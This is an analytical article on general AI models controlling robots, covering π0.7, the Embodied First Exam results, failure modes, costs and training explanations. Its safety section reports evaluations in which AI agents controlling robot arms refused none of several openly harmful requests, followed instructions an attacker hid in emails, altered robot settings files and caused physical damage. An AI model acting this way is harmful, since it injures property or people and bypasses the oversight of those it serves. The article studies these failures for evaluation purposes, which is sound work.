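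The researchers also used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. The robot could then do the task without a human coach about as well as it had with one. Training the second model required no new recordings of arm movements, only a record of what the coach had said and when.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, a researcher named Shi says that the success rate in an early air fryer experiment rose from 5 percent to 95 percent after about half an hour spent improving the explanation in the prompt. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, but a change that large suggests that a low score can reflect a poor prompt as well as a lack of skill.

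It is hard to tell how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence says in its announcement of *π0.7* (2026) that a long search of its own recordings found two in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket closed or moved it. The training data also included related material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. Ai and colleagues add that similar appliances appeared in videos of people.

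Physical Intelligence says the recordings look "quite different" from what π0.7 did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is nearly the same sequence as loading a sweet potato, but with a different robot and object. The demonstration is therefore decent evidence that π0.7 can adapt a few examples to another robot, but weak evidence that it can invent a way to use an appliance. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large to establish which tasks are truly new, and argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills.

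The paper reports success rates of 60 to 80 percent for unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with more than 90 percent for many familiar tasks. For the air fryer, it reports average progress instead of a success rate. The robot gets one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so an average of 75 percent could mean that the robot never completed all four steps.

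### What came from robots

Another experiment with π0.7 shows that its performance on new tasks depends on the variety of its robot data. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied 20 percent of this data and another without a random 20 percent. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short, unseen tasks such as scooping rice into a rice cooker. Both versions started from the same web-trained model, so web knowledge did not make up for the missing variety of movement.

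Extra demonstrations also helped with folding laundry, even when they were slower or less tidy, but only if each one was labeled for quality. Without labels, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the robot worse. Web pages contain no record of how a particular arm moved and how well the attempt went.

π0.7 could nevertheless adapt a skill to a different body. Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding on small robot arms, then asked π0.7 to fold a shirt with two large industrial arms. It had trained on those arms, but never for folding. It succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who also had no practice at folding with those arms, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time by remote control. The operators had often tilted the small grippers to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the large ones straight down, which suited their position better. It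 was therefore not just replaying recorded movements.

Pictures of the intended result helped with this task, and they let web knowledge influence the robot's movements. A separate image model, pretrained on web images and videos, draws what the cameras should show when the next step is complete. π0.7 then works out how to move the robot to reach that result. The pictures were critical to success when the robot was asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because the robot data only showed food moving the other way. The image model could draw the reversed goal, but π0.7 still needed robot data to learn how to reach it.

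VLAs learn what instructions mean, how to recognise things, and roughly what a finished step looks like mainly from web data, and they learn most of their movement from robot data. This division may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which outscored all 40 trained policies on the RoboDojo leaderboard even though the experimenters gave it no robot training. RT-2 had to turn an image straight into an action, whereas GPT-6 Astra can reason about distances and read an error report before it moves again.

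Developers who use VLAs still expect to need data from their own robots. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers upload this data, fine-tune the company's latest models on it and run the fine-tuned models remotely. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) says that starting from a general robot model substantially reduces the data needed for a new task, place or machine.

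## Failures of precision, speed and safety

Most of the studies described so far fixed in advance how the model would control the robot. Wang and colleagues let the model choose in their Embodied First Exam. They also varied what the agent could observe and whether it could start over, which helps explain why general models fail.

### What the exam tests

The exam has 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots, from single arms to humanoids and drones. The tasks include household chores, furniture assembly, painting and full matches of soccer or badminton. The researchers built 411 of the tasks and adapted the rest from 26 existing benchmarks.

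Eight agents attempted a core set of 456 hard tasks. Each agent was a model in a harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. It had one attempt per task, with a time limit of 30 minutes to four hours, and a separate program checked whether it had met the goal.

In the Standard Setting, the agent works much as it would with a real robot. It receives joint readings, plus images and depth measurements from calibrated cameras, but not the positions of objects. It can't reset the scene unless the task allows a few resets. The simulator pauses while the model is thinking. The Realtime Setting is the same except that the simulator keeps running during this time, in some cases at a fraction of normal speed.

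In the Privileged Setting, the agent has direct access to the simulator. It can look up the exact position of every object, try a movement, reset the scene and try again until time runs out. It usually submits a recording of the robot's commands, which the researchers replay in a fresh copy of the scene.

| Agent | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391 tests) | Realtime (54 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
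| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity CLI | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro in Claude Code | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity CLI | 6.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max in Claude Code | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DeepSeek Harness | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% |
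| GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code | 2.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The columns cover different sets of tasks. On the 391 tasks that have both a Standard and a Privileged test, GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent in the Standard Setting and 77 percent in the Privileged Setting. It solved 191 tasks only in the Privileged Setting and four only in the Standard Setting. For most of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra can find a sequence of commands that works if it has full information and unlimited practice. This has limited use in a home, because a fixed sequence works for only one exact arrangement of objects.

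The ranking depends partly on the harness, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is a result for the model and Codex together. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 percent of the Standard tests in Codex but only 22 percent in Claude Code, where Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each solved 25 percent. That comparison may be unfair to GPT-6 Astra, because the researchers needed an adapter to connect it to another company's harness. But Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in Codex (26 percent) as in Claude Code. Gemini 4 Argon did better in Codex (29 percent) than in its own harness, Antigravity CLI (24 percent), possibly because Antigravity CLI ends the session when Gemini's content filter blocks a reply.

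The strongest agents also solved partly different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them solved 64 Standard tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, and the three together solved 48 percent. Some of these differences are probably due to luck, since each agent had only one attempt.

### Exact positions and second chances

Unlike a model in the Privileged Setting, a model in the Standard Setting doesn't know exactly where things are and usually can't start again. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra exact locations and the ability to start again, first separately and then together, on the 391 tasks.

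| What GPT-6 Astra had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | 28% |
| The exact position and motion of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets | 53% |
| Both | 68% |
| The full Privileged Setting | 77% |

The starting figure is 28 percent instead of 30 because about 50 of the tasks ran in real time.

Exact positions closed about a third of the gap and resets closed about half, so poor perception was only part of the problem. The two gains nearly add up, which suggests that they mostly fix different failures. The remaining nine points may come from other privileges, such as advancing the physics one step at a time.

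Resets let GPT-6 Astra save the scene just before a difficult step and return to it after a mistake, without repeating the earlier work. Two-thirds of its successes with resets came in a run that started from a saved scene, and only 14 percent came on the first try. A robot in a real kitchen can try again after a missed grasp, but it can't undo a mistake like spilling milk.

Some of the benefit may also be luck. Even if the model learned nothing from its failures, a step that works one time in five would succeed at least once in ten tries about 89 percent of the time. These experiments can't separate this effect from learning.

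Other tests suggest that models do learn from practice, within narrow limits. Berman and colleagues gave models an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had them plan every command for a four-legged robot in advance, without a camera. Models generally struggled at first, but all improved with practice, and Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The models had apparently learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

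Wang and colleagues also saw improvement when two agents used a real robot arm to play a buzz wire game, in which the player guides a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65 percent of the wire in its first four trials and 94 percent in its last four, and finished in the final two. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 35 to 62.5 percent but never finished. Each agent played only one series of eight trials, so chance could explain part of the improvement. The game is also unusually forgiving, since a mistake only sets off a buzzer.

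### Tight fits and loose placements

Wang and colleagues divided 427 of the core tasks into stages to find out where attempts fail. AI agents then reviewed the failed attempts and labelled the stage where each one failed. A stage's failure rate is the number of attempts that failed there divided by the number that reached it.

The researchers call a stage precise if it needs a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. A stage is coarse if the robot only has to grasp something, get it into a container or general area, or open or close something. The table gives failure rates for all eight agents.

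| Stage | Privileged | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button or lever | 1% | 2% |
| Close | 5% | 9% |
| Place | 23% | 35% |
| Open | 29% | 47% |
| Put into a container | 28% | 48% |
| Insert | 25% | 62% |
| Assemble | 34% | 80% |
| Clean | 33% | 84% |

Inserting and assembling count as precise stages, cleaning belongs to neither group, and the others count as coarse. In the Privileged Setting, where the agents had full information and could practise, they failed at 22 percent of both precise and coarse stages. In the Standard Setting, the failure rate rose to 56 percent at precise stages and 38 percent at coarse ones. The difference in increase is smaller but still clear among stages that the same agent reached in both settings, where the failure rate rose by 25 points at precise stages and 15 at coarse ones.

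Exact positions alone barely helped GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that precise work requires more than better measurements. Wang and colleagues took the Standard tests that the model had failed and counted how many it solved with each kind of help. Because it would pass some of these tests on any second attempt, they compared the results with a repeat run that gave no help and also hid the signal that a task was complete.

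| What GPT-6 Astra had | Precise-stage failures solved (of 91) | Coarse-stage failures solved (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 19% | 14% |
| Exact positions | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |

Knowing where things were helped a great deal at coarse stages, which fits the finding that older models improved sharply when a cursor showed them how far away an object was. At precise stages, exact positions seem to have helped only when the model could also retry, possibly because it can't tell from a part's position how the part will slip or catch once it touches another.

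Two attempts to fit the front guard onto a fan failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 held the guard at least 36 degrees off the correct angle, when the task allowed at most 5, and pushing harder moved the whole fan. The label attributes the failure to a wrong estimate of how the guard was sitting in the robot's hand, so better perception might have prevented it. GPT-6 Astra got the guard into place twice, but it came off when the robot's fingers let go, so this attempt seems to have needed a better way of releasing the guard.

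The labels are weaker evidence than the success rates. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model related to GPT-6 Astra, wrote most of them from videos and logs, and they often don't show whether a wrong estimate or a wrong movement caused a failure. The results with exact positions and resets are more reliable for telling these apart, though they cover only GPT-6 Astra.

### Groceries, a lunch box and a robot that tips over

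The largest group of core tasks comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, Stanford's benchmark of household activities. It supplies 71 of the 456 tasks, all for a two-armed robot on a moving base. Its simulator tracks whether food has been sliced or cooked, and an object counts as delivered only if the robot has released it and it has come to rest. In the Standard Setting, the three strongest agents each failed at least half of these tests.

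One task is to carry a tomato and a carton of milk from a car to the fridge, then close the car and the fridge. The robot has to open the garage door and the fridge before it can put anything away. GPT-6 Astra completed this task in the Privileged Setting. In the Standard Setting, Claude Opus 5.5 opened both doors and put the tomato in the fridge, but the robot fell over while carrying the milk through the doorway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash picked up the tomato and dropped it.

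All eight agents failed the lunch box task. The robot had to pack two apple halves, a sandwich and a cookie from a cutting board, then fetch a bottle of tea from the fridge and leave the fridge closed. GPT-6 Astra packed all the food in about four minutes of simulated time, then tipped the robot over on the way to the fridge with nothing in its hands. Gemini 4 Argon packed the same food in 85 seconds but mistook a tall dark cabinet for the fridge. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the sandwich behind the box. Of the five weaker agents, only Kimi 3.1 Pro packed anything. No agent completed the task in the Privileged Setting either, even with exact positions and unlimited practice.

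The strongest agents usually found the right objects for these tasks and worked in a sensible order, but failed because they then lost an object or made the robot lose its balance. In another task, which required putting three batteries in a wastebasket, all three of the strongest agents delivered the first battery and then tipped the robot over on the way to the second.

Slow thinking didn't cause these falls, because the simulator was paused while the models thought. At least one fall happened because the model moved the robot without looking. While carrying sheets of plywood, Claude Opus 5.5 drove the robot backwards and sideways with a single command and didn't check the cameras until the robot had hit a curb and tipped over. In the Privileged Setting, the same model had completed this task by testing each stage in its own copy of the simulator, where it could simply reset after a fall.

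### Why a fixed arm can wait and a walking robot cannot

The model's thinking time also matters, except in a simulator that pauses for each decision. Even without extended reasoning, the models that Berman and colleagues tested made only 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second. Controlling a legged robot's joints requires 83 a second, roughly 200 to 400 times as many.

A simple calculation shows why a robot on legs can't wait. Treat the robot as a weight at height h on top of a rigid pole. If it starts with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is about

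θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a weight 70 centimetres above the floor, a lean of one degree grows to about 21 degrees in one second. A model that answers every 2.5 to 5 seconds would find the robot on the floor.

A fixed arm can wait between commands because its controllers hold the joints at the last angles the model sent, and the plate stays where it is. Waiting causes trouble if something else is moving, such as water pouring from a jug or an object slipping from the gripper.

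Faster general models would narrow the speed gap with purpose-built networks, but the gap is large, and reasoning can widen it. In the locomotion test in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, each GPT-6 Astra call took 40 seconds, while a purpose-built network took about 0.08 seconds, making GPT-6 Astra roughly 500 times slower.

Trained motor policies reduce the wait by producing movements in batches. The robot that Macesanu and colleagues used takes 30 commands a second, and their version of π0.5 predicts one second of commands at a time. A general model can also send several commands at once, but the robot then moves further before the model sees the result, as happened with the plywood.

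A better way around the delay is to write a program that reads the sensors and sends commands by itself. Agents in the Embodied First Exam seem to have used programs for this reason. In a sample of attempts, they mostly chose each movement themselves in the Standard Setting, but used a program in 97 percent of Realtime attempts. In a badminton match, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that tracked the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. It revised the program whenever play paused, and won 11–4.

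Programs didn't fully make up for the delay. Of the 54 tasks with both Standard and Realtime tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 with pauses and 4 without, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 with pauses and 5 without. GPT-6 Astra's drop was proportionally smaller. Part of its trouble seems to be getting a program right without practice, because unlimited resets raised its success rate on 50 of the Realtime tests from 30 to 64 percent.

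An agent with a graphics processor and enough time can instead train a network to move the robot. Wang and colleagues tested this with a soccer match in which each side controlled two humanoid robots, joint by joint. Agents given a graphics processor and training software trained a network in 17 of 20 Standard and Realtime attempts. They won four matches, all with a trained network. In 20 attempts without them, agents wrote walking routines by hand and won no matches.

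GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with the equipment but lost 3–13 without it, and its robots fell 59 times in the loss. The version with the equipment also included practice copies of the match and an example of how to train a walking policy, so the processor alone may not explain the difference. But the result is consistent with HomeBody's reliance on a trained controller for balance.

### What an attempt costs

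Providers charge for language models by the token, and controlling a robot uses a great many tokens. In 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot team recorded 1.13 billion tokens (about 23 million per attempt) when GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly, and 625 million (about 12 million per attempt) when it supervised π0.5.

The totals are so large because the model rereads most of its history at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, the model reads about kn²/2 tokens over n turns, so 100 turns at a hypothetical 2,000 tokens each would come to 10 million. Around 97 percent of the Galbot team's tokens were cached input, meaning text the model had already processed, for which providers usually charge much less. The model wrote only about 42,000 tokens per attempt under direct control and 26,000 when supervising.

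Supervision used even fewer tokens per completed task, about 26 million compared with 87 million under direct control, because it succeeded more often. But handing over the movements doesn't always reduce the number of requests. On the Galbot team's kitchen tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had to review what π0.5 proposed, so it needed a median of 108 requests per attempt when supervising, compared with 85 when controlling the robot itself.

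Wang and colleagues priced the models' attempts at the rates that providers listed in November 2026. An attempt by GPT-6 Astra in the Standard Setting cost $27 on average, about four times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per solved test of about $80 for GPT-6 Astra and a little under $30 for each of the other two. Part of that difference may come from GPT-6 Astra solving harder tests.

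For every agent, the median failed attempt in the Standard Setting cost more than the median successful one. These tasks were hard and had long time limits, so an ordinary chore would probably cost less. Even so, Jia and colleagues paid $7 to $24 for each successful run on their real arm, which is far more than folding a towel would be worth to most people.

### Damage and dangerous requests

A robot can do harm while trying to follow a reasonable instruction, as when GPT-6 Astra damaged equipment in Zhang and colleagues' real-robot trials. Berman and colleagues also tried colouring their four-legged robot's camera image to show distance. Claude Opus 4.6 often discussed the colours correctly, but at a cluttered corner it turned the robot towards plants and a water cooler instead of the open space.

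A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asks. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 36 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In some tasks, the request was harmless in itself but dangerous in the scene the robot could see. In others, the user deliberately asked for something harmful, or an attacker had hidden instructions in material the model had to read, such as an email. The models were GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, all in Codex.

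None of the models refused a task or asked for confirmation before acting. The share of tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome ranged from 72 percent for GPT-6 Astra at low effort to 94 percent for the same model at high effort. The lower figure reflects more failed attempts to carry out the task rather than better judgement, since the model never refused.

These rates don't measure the risk in ordinary use, because Sun and Zhang designed every task to have a dangerous outcome. They also counted some attacks on the robot's settings as successful as soon as the model changed a file, before the arm had moved. All three models came from OpenAI and used the same harness, so other models might behave differently. It is still striking that the models refused none of the requests, since some were openly harmful.

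Sun and Zhang then had GPT-6 Astra try five of the tasks once each on a real arm, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. In one, the model had to wipe an object with a tissue, and the robot did so even though the tissue was visibly wet and the object was a bare computer memory module. Another trial is harder to interpret because the paper describes the instruction both as carrying a cup of water over a memory module and as pouring the liquid onto a circuit board, which states the harm outright.

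The wet tissue example suggests that a model can miss a danger it would probably recognise if it were described in writing, which is consistent with Bhamidipaty and colleagues' results with Claude models.

The Embodied First Exam has 72 safety tasks, 50 of them in the core set. Wang and colleagues paired dangerous requests with harmless ones of the same kind, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. In some tasks the hazard is hidden or appears only after the robot has started. The verifier checks what physically happens in the simulation, regardless of what the agent says.

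GPT-6 Astra's lead was least secure on these tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved eight that GPT-6 Astra failed, and Gemini 4 Argon solved another five that both other models failed. The published results don't separate the successes that came from refusing a dangerous request from those that came from handling objects better. In some failed attempts, an agent completed every stage of the task, usually while breaking a safety rule.

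Agents did much better on another group of tasks, ManiGuard, where the instruction states the safety rules. It was the only group in which the three strongest agents together succeeded in at least 60 percent of their Standard attempts. The group has only seven core tasks, so this is modest evidence that models follow a written rule more reliably than they notice an unstated danger. Following a written rule can still require precision. In one task, the robot had to tip a potato from a tray into a box without touching the potato. GPT-6 Astra got it into the box but failed because a finger had touched it while the robot was adjusting its grip on the tray.

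## What the training of these models supplies

GPT-6 Astra often succeeds with robots that its experimenters never trained it to use, whereas GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, almost always fails. There are five plausible explanations for Astra's ability, and more than one may be right. Each predicts something different if it is the main cause.

| Possible source of the ability | What it predicts |
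|---|---|
| Knowledge of procedures and objects, learned from text | Any model that writes well about household tasks will control a robot fairly well |
| Spatial knowledge from images, 3D files and code | Models will improve at robot control and at computer-aided design together |
| Habits of acting, checking and correcting, from reinforcement learning on coding and computer use | Models will gain most where they get feedback and can try again |
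| Robot data or benchmark material in the training set | Models will do best on familiar robots and published tasks |
| Help from the harness and prompt | Different models will do about equally well in the same harness |

### Twenty-five times as many successes

The best evidence for choosing between them comes from the RoboDojo trials by Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5. Both models had the same tasks, prompts, images and motion-planning software. GPT-5.5 never succeeded in three of the benchmark's five categories. Even with partial credit, it scored 1.13 out of 100, compared with 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra, so it seldom got even partway through a task.

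A moderate improvement at each step of a task could produce the whole 25-fold gap in results. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which have to work, and the model gets each one right with probability q. It then completes the task with probability q¹⁰. GPT-6 Astra's success rate corresponds to q = 0.86 and GPT-5.5's to q = 0.62. The figure for GPT-5.5 is probably too high, because at 62 percent per step it would get through the first three steps about a quarter of the time and should have earned more partial credit than it did.

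The improvement may also have been less sudden than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved most of Chen and colleagues' easier tabletop tasks with only three tools.

GPT-6 Astra is no longer the only general model that can control a robot. In the Embodied First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each solved about a quarter of the Standard tests, compared with a third for GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), describes Claude Opus 5.5 as slightly stronger than GPT-6 Astra at controlling robots. An explanation of this success therefore has to apply to recent models from three companies but not to GPT-5.5.

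### What GPT-5.5 already had

Knowing household procedures does not meet that requirement. GPT-3, a much older model than GPT-5.5, could already plan everyday activities in ways that most judges approved. RoboDojo's prompts also described each task to every model and explained how the benchmark would score it.

Such knowledge is probably still necessary. GPT-6 Astra's largest leads over trained policies came on tasks like solving an equation with numbered blocks, where much of the difficulty is knowing what to do. But knowledge is not enough, because the model also has to put the gripper in the right place. GPT-5.5 can presumably solve a simple equation too, yet it succeeded in only 2.75 percent of attempts in the category that includes such tasks.

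The same comparison is evidence against the harness as the main cause. The prompt described the directions of the axes, the height of the table, the positions of the arms' bases and how far the arms could reach. It also accounts for some behaviour that looks ingenious in the recordings. While inserting tubes, GPT-6 Astra moved its free arm so that the wrist camera could see the rack. The prompt recommends this when an arm is idle, and GPT-5.5 received the same advice.

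A harness makes a considerable difference once a model can use it. On RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a success rate of 57.1 percent with the standard step limit and 69.2 percent with ten times as many steps. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026), an Nvidia study reached 74.8 percent on the same benchmark, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialised model. 虎嗅网 adds that GPT-6 Astra reached 74.8 percent using Codex and 66.3 percent under direct control.

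More information about the robot can also save time. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports time savings from adding records of practice in simulation or files describing the robot's body to the basic interface, though it tested each condition only three times.

Weaker models may gain more from a better harness. Berman and colleagues raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate about fivefold by giving it a cursor, but a gain of that size would still leave GPT-5.5 below 5 percent on RoboDojo.

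Nvidia has also done the reverse experiment, keeping a harness and replacing the model. When the team switched its program-writing system, ASPIRE, to GPT-6 Astra, success rose to 99 percent on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro and 100 percent on seven tasks from robosuite, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). ASPIRE debugs its programs over many simulated runs, so these are not first-attempt scores. Still, they suggest that the model had been limiting the system more than the harness had.

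### What OpenAI has disclosed about robot data

OpenAI could easily have included robot recordings in the training data for only one of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5. Its public documents do not settle whether it did. The launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra does not mention robots. It attributes the model's gains to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments", meaning office work such as documents and spreadsheets. The three-paragraph section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model learned from "diverse datasets" but does not list them. The company's separate summary of training content refers to private datasets and material from vendors, which are broad enough categories to include robot recordings.

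OpenAI had robot data. It began building a collection laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, and by January 2026 about 100 people worked there in three shifts, according to a Business Insider investigation cited in 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* describes how the workers steer robot arms by moving small 3D-printed copies of them. If 100 people each recorded four usable hours a day for 250 days, they would produce more than 11 years of recordings, whereas the largest remote-control dataset in Goldberg's comparison held about one year.

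None of these sources says whether the recordings were used to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's account of its plans suggests that they were not the main cause of its success with robots. A spokesperson told Shao (2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*) that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers had expected to make progress in robotics by building on Sora, a model that generates video. They then found that general models could control robots directly, and OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into the teams that build those models. If OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-6 Astra to control robots, it would have had less reason to change its plans. However, this is the company's own explanation, and the training data could still have included some robot data.

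The pattern of GPT-6 Astra's successes is better evidence. The model does badly at inserting tubes and building towers, while policies trained on demonstrations do well at both. Its lead over those policies is largest in the RoboDojo category that has no demonstrations. Training on many robot recordings should produce roughly the opposite pattern, although it might have taught the model how numbers relate to movements in an image without making it precise.

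Memorised movements would also have been useless when Zhang and colleagues reversed the axes or mirrored the images, but the model still picked up the object in at least half of those attempts.

The training data may also include solutions to the benchmark's tasks. The paper describing RoboDojo appeared in July 2026, only about two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which left little time for RoboDojo solutions to enter the training data. But some of the tasks are older, including one of the model's best, pushing a T-shaped block into place, which has been a standard test in robotics research for years. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of contamination as "unquantified rather than ruled out".

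Anthropic's progress makes it less likely that a secret OpenAI dataset fully explains the results. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues wrote that a chat model with "no robotics training" could, on a good run, put a plate on a stove. They were describing the Claude models they tested, not the later Claude Opus 5.5, which came much closer to GPT-6 Astra. Still, undisclosed data could explain both companies' results only if both had similar data.

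### A pinball game invented for the test

Outsiders cannot search a company's training set, but they can test its models on a task created after they were trained. Berman and colleagues did this with TwinFlipper. They worried that simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, appear so often in training data that a model might reproduce a known solution.

In TwinFlipper, the model controls a set of pinball flippers in a simulator. Its score is the total time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything, before it drops past the flippers. Careful, repeated bounces keep the ball in the air much longer than the obvious approach of hitting it as hard as possible. Small differences in timing change where the ball goes next, so a fixed sequence of hits is unlikely to work for long.

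The researchers kept the pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot as familiar tasks for comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 beat their two predecessors at writing programs even for the new game, TwinFlipper. If the newer models had improved only by memorising more solutions, they should have pulled ahead only on the familiar tasks. Every model did poorly when it had to choose each flipper movement itself.

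The newer models pulled ahead mainly on later attempts, which is even more informative because a model that remembered a solution should have had its advantage from the start.

TwinFlipper cannot exclude all memorised help. A model could still draw on programs for other ball games or on the simulator's documentation, though most people would call that ordinary knowledge. The game also requires little or no vision, and the study came before GPT-6 Astra. Berman and colleagues have now described the game publicly, so future models may train on the description, which would make the test less useful.

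Robot researchers can apply the same method to household tasks. For example, Wang and colleagues built 411 of their exam's tasks themselves. Comparing models' scores on those tasks with their scores on tasks adapted from older benchmarks would help measure contamination, if the two groups were equally difficult.

### Drawings, screens and three-dimensional shapes

The second explanation has some appeal, because OpenAI demonstrated GPT-6 Astra's spatial skills before anyone publicly connected it to a robot. Its launch videos included 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Williams writes that this jump in spatial reasoning led people to ask whether the model might also be good at robotics.

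A computer-aided design (CAD) file can specify each part's position, size and orientation. A model that writes such a file and then views an image of the result can learn how changing the numbers changes the image. Choosing a gripper position requires the same connection in reverse, from an image to numbers. Computer use provides related practice, because the model has to convert what it sees on the screen into click coordinates.

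GPT-6 Astra improved at both. The comparison in OpenAI's announcement is with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD: computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro: finding items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0: computer tasks, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 99.9% |

Error rates fell by about three-quarters on BenchCAD and two-thirds on ScreenSpot-Pro. Locating things that much more accurately could matter a great deal over ten steps.

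This evidence is circumstantial, however, because GPT-6 Astra improved at many things at once, including some that are unlikely to have helped it control a robot. For example, its score for transcribing string quartets from sheet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84. The gains in design and robot control may share a cause without one having led to the other. OpenAI has not said how much CAD material it used for training.

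Some results are also evidence against a general skill with three-dimensional space. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra completed only four of 36 scenes that required movements such as carrying a long bar through a gap, even though designing parts that fit together would seem to require similar reasoning. Extra training on spatial questions also made little difference to the robot policies that Lin and colleagues built from a smaller model. Knowledge of shapes may better explain how the model reaches roughly the right place than how it moves an object along a precise path.

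### Practice at acting and checking

OpenAI's system card says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". A model that learned to do this by debugging programs could also do it when controlling a gripper, although a dropped plate is harder to undo than a bad code edit.

The strongest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must find out what each control does, work out the goal and then reach it. A robot with unknown controls presents much the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 times as high as its predecessor, by far the largest gain in the table.

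Part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain comes from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The score of 99.9 percent came from a harness that also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the more generous harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average, so it was not finding solutions by trying everything.

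The model kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In another test, a maze game where it could run code, it wrote separate programs to find a route, fight guards, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. It has taken similar steps when working with robots, such as lifting a pair of scissors a few millimetres to check its grip.

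ARC-AGI-3 resembles a paused simulator more than a kitchen. Nothing in its games changes until the player acts, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas a cup in a kitchen can slip differently each time. If practice at games and software is the main source of the ability to operate a kitchen robot, GPT-6 Astra should do well when it has time to think, clear feedback and a chance to recover, and badly when it lacks these. The Embodied First Exam found roughly this pattern, since unlimited resets raised the model's success rate from 28 to 53 percent.

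In another test of learning by trial and error, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. The program had to set 45 joint positions 20 times a second. The model could read the score and find out which keys had sounded after each attempt, but it had no fingering instructions, internet access or trained policy. After 33 runs, including a final check, its two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.902 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same set-up.

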